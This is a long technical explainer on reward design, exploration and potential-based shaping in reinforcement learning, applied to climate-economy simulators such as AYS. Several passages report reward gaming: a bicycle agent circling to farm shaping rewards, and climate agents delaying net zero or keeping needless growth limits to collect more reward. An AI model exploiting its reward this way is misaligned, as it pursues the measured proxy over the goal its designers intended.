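Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that, when nothing is assumed about an environment's structure, any learning algorithm must in the worst case try about half of all possible action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. For a choice between two actions each year for 35 years, that means about 17 billion episodes. But agents often learn games with long horizons, so the number of steps alone can't explain why learning is hard.

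The researchers explain the difference with a very simple algorithm. At the first decision, the agent tries each action m times, acts at random for the rest of each episode, and averages the returns. It keeps the action with the highest average, moves on to the second decision and repeats the process. If one action at a time is not enough, it can compare all sequences of the next k actions instead. With A actions to choose from and T steps, the algorithm needs T²Aᵏm steps of experience, which can be written as T²Aᴴ, where

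H = k + log_A m

H is the effective horizon, using the best choice of k and m. With two actions, k = 1 and m = 32, H is 6, so the algorithm needs 2,240 episodes for 35 yearly choices.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the effective horizon under three rewards. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the real one. If every correct action immediately earns 1 point, it is short, and it stays just as short if the agent receives all those points at the end. In this theory, therefore, a delay alone does not make a problem hard. The difficulty depends on whether a good action still improves the average result when random actions follow it.

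In the carbon-price example, suppose the agent must learn whether a high price is better in the first year, and it chooses all later prices at random. The last column below gives the number of runs it needs with each first-year price before the difference in average reward is twice the typical chance variation. For the last reward listed, the column instead gives the average number of runs with a high first-year price before one succeeds.

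| Reward given in year 35 | Chance that a random path earns it | Runs needed with each first price |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each high-price year | Almost every path earns some points | About 70 |
| 1 for at least 20 high-price years | 1 in 4 | About 130 |
| 1 for at least 30 high-price years | 1 in 89,000 | About 340,000 |
| 1 for 35 high-price years | 1 in 34 billion | About 17 billion |

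All four rewards arrive at the end, and three are binary. The binary reward with the loose threshold needs only about twice as many runs as the graded one. The difficulty comes from the strict thresholds, which random paths almost never reach.

To test the theory, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated every possible state of 155 small video games and grid puzzles. In 104 of them, the actions that were best when followed by random play were also the best overall. PPO solved 80 of these 104, but only 15 of the other 51. The training time predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual training time, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

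Economies and epidemics also involve chance. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action. In more than half of the environments, an agent could still do nearly as well as possible by choosing the action that looked best if all later actions were random.

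Nobody can calculate the effective horizon without a full list of states, which a large climate-economy simulator with continuous variables doesn't have. Designers can still try the basic test by fixing the first price, choosing the rest at random and checking whether the average reward changes. This test can mislead in deep sea. With seven decisions, each high price carries a penalty of 0.01/7, or about 0.0014. A high first price leaves a 1 in 64 chance of the prize, worth about 0.016 on average, so it looks better than a low one. With 12 or more decisions, the chance of the prize is worth less than the penalty, so a low first price looks better.

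Malegaonkar and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, an agent needs no lookahead and can simply take the action with the highest expected immediate reward. The first is that calculating the reward correctly requires tracking everything the agent has to remember. The second is that extra guidance about the future would not improve the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead. The second condition comes close to assuming the result, but it is a useful check on a dense reward. A reward of yearly output minus climate damage will often fail it, because a carbon price lowers output long before it reduces damage.

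### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

Random deviations work badly in deep sea because they rarely add up to a long journey in one direction. The randomised method of Osband and colleagues commits the agent to a plan for a whole episode:

1. The agent keeps a range of estimates of what each action is worth, all plausible given its experience so far.
2. At the start of an episode, it picks one of these estimates at random.
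3. It follows that estimate until the episode ends, even if the early steps cost something.
4. It adds the new experience to its data and updates the range.

The agent's reward estimates differ widely where it has little experience, so some are high for places it has never reached. The agent visits those places because of the high estimates. Once it has learned what is there, the estimates converge and it stops using episodes to explore those places.

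In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Osband, Doron and colleagues tested three algorithms on deep sea problems of 10 to 50 steps. Only the algorithm designed for this kind of exploration handled the larger problems. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reports a similar result. Two methods based on uncertainty handled large problems, but soft Q-learning, which encourages varied actions, did not.

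These methods help when the agent can recognise states it has visited before. A deep sea grid with 50 rows has over a quadrillion paths but only 2,500 cells, so an agent can learn the grid without trying every path. If every path led to a different state and only one gave a reward, any exploration method might have to try almost every path to find it. A policy simulator with continuous variables rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the agent must apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, such as two futures with almost the same carbon and output.

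A simpler approach is to give the agent a bonus for reaching new states. Osband and colleagues warn that this works only if the measure of novelty suits the task. Otherwise, an agent could spend its time producing unusual but undesirable economies. In the invisible-path experiment, either of two bonuses ended the standstill that the charge had caused. Two types of agent then succeeded in 55% to 59% of episodes, but two with weaker memories succeeded in only 13% to 17%. When the agent was already rewarded for progress along the path, one of the bonuses lowered success for four of the five types. Climate negotiations add a further difficulty because several agents learn at once. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that researchers have done much less work on uncertainty-driven exploration in that setting.

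### Learning from failed episodes

A failed episode still shows how to reach the state in which it ended. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this to train agents on binary rewards without adding intermediate ones. The agent receives the target as one of its inputs. Suppose the target is at most 480 parts per million of carbon dioxide and an output of at least 150, but the episode ends at 520 and 160. The agent stores the episode once as a failure to reach the original target and again as a success for a target of 520 and 160. Learning about the easier target can then help it with slightly harder ones. As the agent improves, its final states, and therefore the relabelled targets, move closer to the original target.

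The researchers first tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent had to turn a row of zeros and ones into a given pattern by changing one digit at a time. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 digits, and with relabelling it solved rows of up to 50. The researchers argue that methods that seek out new states would not have solved the longest rows, because there are too many states to visit. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, the standard algorithm always failed, while the version with relabelling almost always succeeded.

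The method works only if the learning algorithm can learn from episodes in which the agent was pursuing a different target, which PPO in its usual form can't do. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapts the method to the family of algorithms that includes PPO. On an eight-digit puzzle, one version learned excellent behaviour more than 400 batches sooner than the same algorithm without relabelling, but got worse with further training.

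Each possible final state must also meet some target that we can name. Such targets are easy to name when they are limits on carbon, output and inequality. A target such as "carbon never exceeded 480" also requires a record of the path.

Finally, relabelling requires that the target affect the simulated world only through the agent's actions. If investors in the simulator respond to an announced limit of 480, the same actions under a limit of 520 would have led to a different result. The agent would then learn something false from the relabelled episode. Designers can avoid this by hiding the target from the rest of the simulation, but then they can't study how announcing it changes behaviour.

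### Starting with easier problems

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains that hindsight relabelling automatically creates a sequence of increasingly difficult targets. Designers can also create such a sequence, called a curriculum, by hand, for example by asking the agent to end below 600 parts per million, then 550, and finally 480. This helps if success at one level makes success at the next reasonably likely. If a mild target needs only slightly higher carbon prices but a strict one needs an entirely different energy system, practice on the mild target may not help.

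Another type of curriculum starts the agent near the end of the episode. In the example with one successful sequence of 35 choices, the designer could first place the agent in the final year, after 34 correct choices. The agent would need two attempts on average to find the last one. The designer would then start it a year earlier, and so on back to the first year. Finding the whole sequence would take about 70 episodes instead of 34 billion.

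This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and it requires states that lie on a successful path. A few such states may be enough in practice, although a designer who knew one for every year would already have the answer. For the hardest robot task, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a single state in which the arm already held the box and started half of the training episodes there. They later found that the agent could learn without this help if some of the targets were easier. Designers of a climate agent could take intermediate states from published scenarios, but they would have to check that the agent can reach those states from today's conditions.

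The reward can also change during training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) includes a reward schedule that begins with dense rewards and gradually moves to a reward for success alone. This gives the agent early guidance and ends training on the final goal. The schedule can still fail if the dense rewards lead the agent into habits that later training can't undo.

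A teacher can guide the agent without changing the reward. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) made robot tasks ten times longer and let the agent occasionally consult an already trained model. The agent learned much faster than with PPO alone. In a climate simulator, the teacher could be a path computed by a conventional solver. The agent would then start close to a reasonable solution, but it might stay there and miss the unfamiliar strategies that reinforcement learning was meant to find.

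## When dense signals change which policy is best

Frequent rewards meant to guide an agent to a goal can instead teach it to pursue a different one. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the target but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on the part of each circle where it headed towards the target.

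A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the problem in a simpler setting. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit and no discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step away from the goal, going forward and back loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

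### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule for reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to make learning easier. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. In a climate simulator, it could be the gap between the carbon level and a limit. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

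F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back.

To see what this does to the return, take an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the added rewards are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) for the first step;
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) for the second;
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) for the third.

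The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same thing happens over n steps. If G is the original return, the new return is

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts at s₀ whatever it does. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the middle term disappears and every path from the same start loses Φ(s₀). The average return of every learned policy then falls by that amount, so the whole ranking of policies does not change.

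The discount factor in F must match the one in the return. Suppose a designer trains with γ = 0.99 but adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The terms no longer cancel exactly, so for each year the agent spends in a state, about 1% of that state's potential remains as extra reward. Over many years, this can change the ranking of policies.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer assumes nothing about how the environment works, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learned policy. Other rewards can still be harmless in a particular simulator, but the designer has to check each case.

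### A carbon limit as a reward and as a potential

In an invented example, a simulator starts at 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide and has a limit of 480. The agent earns 100 points for reaching net-zero emissions, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 35 years. One learned policy reaches net zero in year 20 and another never does. To keep the arithmetic simple, carbon dioxide rises by one part per million a year under both. The discount factor is 0.99.

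The designer wants to guide the agent with the distance below the limit, which starts at 55. The designer could give that distance as a reward every year, or use it as the potential and give its discounted change as the reward.

| Reward | Return if net zero comes in year 20 | Return if it never comes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for net zero | 82.6 | 0 |
| The same, plus the distance each year | 899.0 | 1,127.6 |
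| The same, plus the discounted change in distance | 27.6 | −55.0 |

If the agent receives the distance itself as a reward, it does better by never reaching net zero, because reaching it would end the episode 15 years early and lose 20 to 34 points for each of those years. If it instead receives the discounted change in distance, the returns for reaching and never reaching net zero both fall by 55, so the gap between them stays at 82.6.

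In the first year, the distance shrinks from 55 to 54, so the agent receives 0.99 × 54 − 55, or −1.54. When it reaches net zero in year 20, the potential drops from 36 to zero, so it receives 100 − 36 = 64. If it waits until year 35 instead, it receives −21 in the last year, so waiting longer doesn't let it keep any of the potential.

A designer could also reward the distance but give it a small weight. In this example, reaching net zero remains the better choice if each part per million is worth less than about 0.27 points. That threshold depends on the simulator, and extending the episode to 50 years would lower it.

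### Why the potential must end at zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a nonzero final potential can make an agent prefer the worse final state. In the example, an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9.

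The same mistake is easy to make in a climate simulator. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for meeting limits on carbon, output and inequality in 2060, without discounting. The potential is again the number of parts per million below 480, and it starts at 55. A path that meets the limits and ends at 448 parts per million gets 1 + 32 − 55 = −22. A path that fails because of a long depression, but ends at 430, gets 0 + 50 − 55 = −5, so the agent prefers it. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the returns are −54 and −55, and the agent prefers the path that meets the limits.

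Grześ stresses that this rule also applies when a time limit cuts off an episode. The final state in 2060 must have zero potential because the episode ends there, even though the world would continue. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but this fails because the states just before the end can have different potentials.

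Some designers deliberately break the rule that the final potential must be zero. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, train language-model agents on long computer tasks, using a potential between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the task is complete. Their method compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. If the final potential were zero, all failed attempts would have the same total, and the agent would learn nothing from a group of failures. Hu and colleagues therefore give the final potential a weight of 0.25, so an attempt earns 1 for success plus 0.25 times its final progress.

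Rewarding partial progress changes the objective. A successful attempt always earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. A policy that succeeds in 10% of attempts and achieves nothing in the rest averages 0.125, while one that never succeeds but always gets 90% of the way averages 0.225. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Some economic simulators similarly use step rewards that add up to a final welfare score.

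### When several agents learn at once

Climate negotiations involve several decision-makers, so researchers often give each region its own agent. There may then be no single best policy, so researchers look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria when all agents share a potential. Grześ notes that the result also holds when each agent has its own potential.

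The final potential must again be zero. In an example that Grześ takes from Devlin and Kudenko, two agents play a two-round game. The first agent can choose a safe branch, which ends with a reward of 9, or a joint branch. On the joint branch, the agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Ending in a mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could switch to the safe branch. But if the designer gives the mismatch a potential of 30 and doesn't reset it to zero, the mismatch is worth 20 and becomes an equilibrium.

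Even with the correct potential, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. The game has one equilibrium worth 10 and another worth 9, and shaping may lead the agents to either by changing what they try early in training. In a study of climate agreements, this could affect whether two regions cooperate.

### Rewards that prolong or end an episode

The net-zero example follows a more general rule, which Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state for rewards that are the same at every step. If the reward is positive, the agent does best by making the episode as long as possible. If it is negative, the agent does best by ending it as soon as possible. A reward of c at each of n steps adds

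c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

to the return, and each extra step makes this sum larger when c is positive and smaller when c is negative. When every episode has the same length, the sum is the same for all paths and has no effect on the ranking.

Whether a constant per-step reward causes problems depends on what ends the episode. It works well in two standard test problems. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point per step for keeping a pole upright, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step until a car reaches the top of a hill. The survival reward of Strnad and colleagues works much like the one in Cart Pole. But if success also ends the episode, a positive per-step reward encourages the agent to delay success, and agents in the AYS model have done this.

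Negative rewards can cause the opposite problem. All the rewards in GCAM-Gym are penalties, but every episode lasts seven rounds, so the agent can't avoid them by ending the episode early. Suppose a designer added a rule that ends the episode when warming passes a danger level. At −0.25 per round, an episode that ended in the third round would score −0.75 and one that lasted all seven would score −1.75, so the agent would do better by passing the danger level early.

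The shaping theorem gives an exact correction. A constant reward of 1 per year is worth 1/(1 − γ) if it continues forever, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If the designer gives 100 instead of 1 in the final year, however the episode ends, the discounted total at the start is always 100, regardless of the episode's length. For a constant penalty of 1, the final reward is −100. The corrected reward of 1 per year corresponds to a potential of −100 in every state except the last.

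A rougher check is to compare the goal's reward with the value of collecting the step reward forever. Malegaonkar and colleagues did this when they rewarded their agents for returning to familiar squares. Collecting that reward forever would have been worth about 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal therefore remained the best behaviour, but the success rate still fell sharply.

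### The best learned policy and the one training finds

Potential-based shaping has the same limitation. It preserves the ranking of policies, but an agent with limited training may end up with a policy far down that ranking. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain why.

Many agents keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. After every step, the agent adjusts the relevant estimate by a fraction of its error. With shaping, that error is

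r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the original reward, a is the action just taken and max Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state. Now take a second agent without shaping and start each of its estimates higher by the potential of the state. Its estimates are Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so both agents make the same corrections if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions in the same way, because adding a constant to every action's estimate in a state doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. Potential-based shaping therefore works like a set of initial estimates. Enough experience will correct them, but bad ones can delay learning for a long time. Wiewiora warns that if the estimates start too low, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the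 number of states and actions.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much an agent's initial Q-values, its first guesses about the long-term reward of each action, matter. The agent had to cross a square grid and received a potential based on its distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide on an empty grid. With a reward only at the goal, the agent found the shortest route within 250,000 steps only when the researchers had added the right constant to the potential, and that constant depended on the initial Q-values. With other constants its performance did not improve, although the best route was the same in every case.

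They then replaced the goal reward with a penalty of 1 for every step. Even with the right constant, agents learned very quickly in some runs and not at all in others. The constant made the potentials strongly negative, so resetting the potential to zero at the end of an episode produced a large positive reward, whether the episode ended at the goal or at the time limit. Some agents kept going back to the square where an earlier episode had run out of time. With unlimited training, they would eventually have found the goal.

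Slow progress creates another difficulty. When the potential is positive, the agent receives a negative shaping reward for any improvement smaller than

Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

Suppose the potential is the distance below the limit in parts per million. At a distance of 55 and γ = 0.99, the distance must grow by about 0.56 in a year to avoid a negative shaping reward. If a good measure increases it by only 0.5, the agent receives 0.99 × 55.5 − 55, or about −0.06. Later rewards make up for this, but early in training the measure looks harmful. Negative potentials instead reward small steps backwards. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially, which reduce the problem. Many climate measures have small effects in any one year, so the problem could matter in a simulator with yearly decisions.

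### A good guide to a bad goal

The theorem compares the shaped reward with the original and doesn't show whether the original was right. For example, the three invented paths that all passed the 2060 test would still tie, because potential-based shaping lowers each score by the same amount. Shaping may help the agent find a passing path sooner, but that path may be the one with the late recession.

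Designers therefore have to decide why they are adding a dense signal. If output is only meant to help the agent learn, they can use it as a potential and avoid the bias towards output that Rudd-Jones and colleagues warn about. If they want people in the simulated world to be better off in the years before 2060, output needs to count in the objective itself, because using it as a potential would remove the preference they wanted to add.

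### When shaping speeds up learning

The ideal potential for a state is the highest return the agent can expect from there. With this potential, the best actions have an expected shaped reward of zero and all others have a negative one, so the agent need not look ahead. In practice, designers have only rough estimates of these returns, but those can still help. Ng and colleagues built potentials from distances and subgoals. In one of their tests, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. A climate designer could use milestones such as the closure of coal plants. The agent would lose the reward if the plants reopened, so it could not accumulate reward by repeatedly closing and reopening them.

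Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyzed how much a rough estimate can speed up learning. They assume that the designer supplies a guess for each state, and that the best achievable return from that state is at most β times the guess. Their algorithm explores less in states with low guesses and caps its own estimate of each state's value at β times the guess. This method differs from adding a potential-based reward, but it relies on the same kind of knowledge.

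The upper limit lets the agent rule out parts of the simulated world. Suppose β is 1.5 and the estimated value of a future with many new coal plants is 0.4. That future can then be worth at most 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If another action leads to a return of 0.7, the agent can stop building the plants after a few trials, without exploring all the states that can be reached only by building them. This saves a lot of exploration when a poor early choice leads to many useless states.

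The guesses also reduce the effect of a long horizon on the reward lost during learning. The main term in the standard bound on this loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Gupta and colleagues' bound replaces one of those two factors with β times the largest guess. For 35 yearly decisions and a single reward of 1 at the end, this reduces 35 × 35 = 1,225 to at most 35 × 1.5, or about 53.

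The researchers tested the algorithm in small mazes. It helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could soon ignore the half leading away from the goal. It helped much less when the agent started at one end and could only explore towards the goal. Guesses with β at 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well in the corridors, but much less accurate guesses slowed learning.

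These results apply to problems with discrete states and a reliable estimate for every state. If the estimate for an unfamiliar but excellent strategy is too low, the upper limit can make the agent abandon that strategy.

Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Most write their dense rewards by hand from what they know about the task, without a guarantee that the best learned policy stays the same.

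## Experiments that change only the reward in a small climate-economy model

Several researchers have compared rewards in the AYS model, which is small enough for an agent to train in within a couple of hours on an ordinary computer. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model to classify possible futures by how much intervention each needs to stay within environmental and economic limits. Because the model is simple, researchers can often work out why a reward led to a particular behaviour.

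### Three equations and two limits

The model tracks three quantities. A is the carbon in the air above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes. Y is the world's yearly economic output. S is the world's knowledge of renewable energy, which the model measures by the amount of renewable energy people have produced so far. With the standard numbers filled in, the three change as follows:

dA/dt = E − A/50

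dY/dt = (0.03 − 0.0000857 × A) × Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

Each year, emissions (E) add carbon to the atmosphere, and oceans, plants and soil take up a fiftieth of the excess. Output grows by 3% minus climate damage, so growth stops when A reaches 350. Knowledge rises with that year's production of renewable energy (R), and a fiftieth of the knowledge fades.

The economy needs one gigajoule of energy for every $147 of output. The share that comes from fossil fuels is

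1 / (1 + (S/σ)²)

where σ is the level of knowledge at which renewable and fossil energy cost the same. The model starts with an eighth of that knowledge, so fossil fuels supply about 98% of all energy. At that level, knowledge fades faster than the small renewable sector can add to it.

The starting point represents the world of about 2015, with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon and an output of $70 trillion. Kittel and colleagues set an upper limit of 345 billion tonnes on excess carbon, which corresponds to about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a lower limit of $40 trillion on output, which was its level in 2000. If nobody intervenes, excess carbon passes its limit after about 22 years.

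Each year, the agent chooses one of four actions. The last two columns below show what each does in the first year.

| Action | What it changes | Output | Renewable knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | +0.9% | −0.5% |
| Limit growth | Halves basic growth to 1.5% | −0.6% | −0.5% |
| Support renewables | Halves their cost relative to fossil fuels | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| Both | Both of these | −0.6% | +0.9% |

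Supporting renewables increases knowledge, but too slowly to keep carbon below its limit. Limiting growth gives knowledge more time to increase, but it shrinks the economy towards the other limit. An agent therefore has to combine the two and stop limiting growth at the right moment.

Without further intervention, the model ends up at one of two points. At the green end point, excess carbon falls to zero while output and renewable knowledge grow forever. At the fossil end point, renewable knowledge has disappeared, carbon stands at 350, just above the limit, and output is stuck at $48 trillion because climate damage cancels all growth.

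An agent can still keep a fossil economy within both limits if it keeps intervening. For example, if it limits growth in two years out of every seven, carbon can settle at about 300 and output at about $41 trillion. Kittel and colleagues call the region where this is possible the "backwaters". From there, the agent can stay within the limits forever, but it can never reach the "shelter", the region where the world stays within the limits without intervention.

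### A reward for staying inside the limits

Strnad and colleagues trained agents in this model with two rewards. The survival reward is 1 for each year within the limits, and the distance reward grows with the distance from them. Each is given every year, so the comparison holds timing fixed. The survival reward is binary, while the distance reward is graded and also favors staying farther from the limits.

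With the distance reward, the agents always found a path to the green end point after enough training. With the survival reward, some agents also did, but others ended up in the backwaters, where they stayed close to the limits and had to intervene repeatedly.

The survival reward is the same for these two futures. At Strnad and colleagues' discount factor of 0.96, a stagnant fossil economy with an output of $41 trillion has a discounted return of 25 if it lasts forever, and so does a world with clean energy and unlimited growth. The agents in the backwaters had therefore found one of the best solutions under this reward. If the researchers wanted the green future, or a world that stays safe without constant intervention, they needed to include it in the reward.

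On both kinds of path, the agents first limited growth and supported renewables at the same time. As output fell towards its limit, they mostly switched to supporting renewables alone. If the world had built up enough renewable knowledge by then, clean energy took over and the path turned towards the green end point; otherwise, knowledge declined to zero. A few years' difference in the timing of the switch could therefore determine which end point the world reached, and the survival reward gave the agent no reason to prefer either.

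### A larger model with later consequences

Strnad and colleagues also used copan:GLOBAL, a model with seven variables: carbon on land, in the air and underground, temperature, population, physical capital and knowledge about renewable energy. The agent could tax carbon, subsidize renewables, protect nature or combine these measures. The carbon limit was the same as in AYS, and consumption had to stay above $7,850 per person per year.

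Successful agents protected nature throughout and subsidized renewables most of the time. They could not tax carbon immediately, because that would have pushed consumption below its limit. They introduced the tax later and removed it once renewables had become cheap.

In this model, agents first learned to do nothing in years 20 to 60, and this inaction broke the carbon limit only after year 100. The discount factor helps explain why this was hard to unlearn. At 0.96, a loss in year 100 counts for less than 9% of its full value to an agent in year 40, and less than 4% to an agent in year 20. Yearly rewards did not signal the danger either, because the world was still within its limits when the agent should have acted.

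The distance reward did help when the agent could not see carbon or temperature figures. In one test, an agent that saw only population, capital and renewable knowledge eventually succeeded about as often as one that saw everything, though it took considerably longer. Its reward during training still depended on carbon, so a dense reward can give an agent information about things it cannot observe directly.

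### Three rewards and four algorithms

Wolf (2022), in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, ran the broadest comparison of rewards in AYS. This master's thesis became the basis of the 2023 paper by Wolf and colleagues. It compares three rewards:

- **Distance:** each year, the agent earns the squared distance between the state of the world and a reference point on the limits.
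- **Distance with policy cost:** the agent earns the same amount, but using one measure halves that year's reward and using both cuts it to a quarter.
- **Sparse:** the agent earns 1 for reaching the green end point and −1 for breaking a limit, and 0 at all other times.

To calculate the distance, Wolf first converts each variable to a scale from 0 to 1 on which the starting value is 0.5. The reference point is 0.59 for carbon and 0.37 for output, which are the two limits, and 0 for renewable knowledge, which has no limit in the model. The distance reward therefore also pays for knowledge. At the start, the formula gives

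(0.50 − 0.59)² + (0.50 − 0.37)² + (0.50 − 0)² ≈ 0.28

and about nine tenths of this comes from knowledge. The following table applies the formulas to four situations and adds the survival reward for comparison.

| Situation | Survival | Distance | Distance with policy cost | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no measures | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Starting point, both measures | 1 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 |
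| Fossil economy at 300 and $41 trillion, no measures that year | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Green end point, no measures | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1, once |

The distance reward measures progress towards the green end point fairly directly. A fossil economy in the backwaters earns almost nothing under this reward, which explains why agents trained with it avoided that state.

Wolf trained four kinds of agent with each reward. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the long-term reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Dueling double DQN is a refined version that also revisits surprising experiences more often. PPO and A2C instead adjust the probability of each action directly and learn only from recent behaviour. A2C is simpler than PPO and uses each batch of experience only once.

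The table below gives the share of all training episodes in which each agent reached the green end point, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Distance | Distance with policy cost | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Dueling double DQN | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A2C | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

In this experiment, all four agents reached the goal most often with the distance reward, which is a proxy, even though only the sparse reward is explicitly defined by reaching the goal.

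But dense rewards were not always easier to learn from in these experiments. PPO and A2C never succeeded with the policy-cost reward, which also arrives every year. They learned to do nothing, which earns four times as much in the first year as using both measures. Doing nothing breaks a limit after about two decades, but an agent can discover that the alternative is better only by giving up most of its reward for many years. As in the deep sea problem, the best path had lower immediate rewards. The two DQN agents still found that path, and the policy cost lowered their success rates by only seven to ten percentage points.

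### Growth limits that the world did not need

The distance reward led to more successes, but it also made the agents keep limiting economic growth after renewable knowledge had grown enough for clean energy to take over. By then, the world would have reached the green end point without these limits.

Wolf gives two explanations. The agents may have slowed the economy to spend more time collecting rewards before the episode ended. Slower growth also lowered emissions, which moved the world further from the carbon limit and increased the reward.

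Because of the scale Wolf used for output, these growth limits barely reduce the agent's reward once the world is rich. An output of $700 trillion, ten times the starting level, counts as 0.91 on the scale from 0 to 1, and doubling it to $1,400 trillion raises the figure only to 0.95. People in that world might still object to losing so much income.

The other two rewards removed this behaviour in the DQN agents. With either reward, the agents first used both measures, then supported renewables alone, and then let the world move towards the green end point with little or no intervention. The policy cost penalised every unnecessary measure. The sparse reward did not penalise measures, but it gave no extra reward for staying further from the limits, and discounting made an early arrival at the end point worth more than a late one.

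Wolf concludes that the distance reward caused the detours because it treats all actions as equal. This can only be part of the explanation, since the sparse reward also treats all actions as equal and did not cause detours. Rewarding extra distance must have mattered too. A designer who wanted to avoid needless growth limits could therefore either penalize them or stop rewarding distance that serves no purpose.

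The rewards made much less difference in the early years. Wolf and colleagues found that, under all three rewards, the DQN agents used both measures 75% of the time in their first 50 actions and supported renewables alone 25% of the time. The model's equations explain why. An agent that does not support renewables loses knowledge, and one that does not limit growth breaks the carbon limit before renewables can take over. Every agent had to pass through this bottleneck to succeed, whatever its reward, but the reward affected whether it got through and what it did afterwards.

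When agents with very different rewards all choose the same early measures, the finding probably reflects the model rather than one designer's choice of reward. The growth limits in later years appeared under only one reward, so that result is much weaker evidence that such limits are good public policy.

### Other explanations for the success rates

The success rates come from only three runs for each combination of agent and reward, but some differences are large compared with the variation between runs. DQN's success rate was 0.59 under the distance reward and 0.43 under the sparse reward, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The effect of the policy cost on DQN is less certain, because the success rate with that cost was 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

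A bigger problem is that Wolf tuned the agents' settings, such as learning speed and the amount of exploration, for the distance reward and then used the same settings for the other two. Tuning took 229 trial runs for PPO alone. The settings for PPO and A2C included very little incentive to try varied actions. This worked with the distance reward, which guides the agent from the start, but was a poor choice for rewards that require more exploration.

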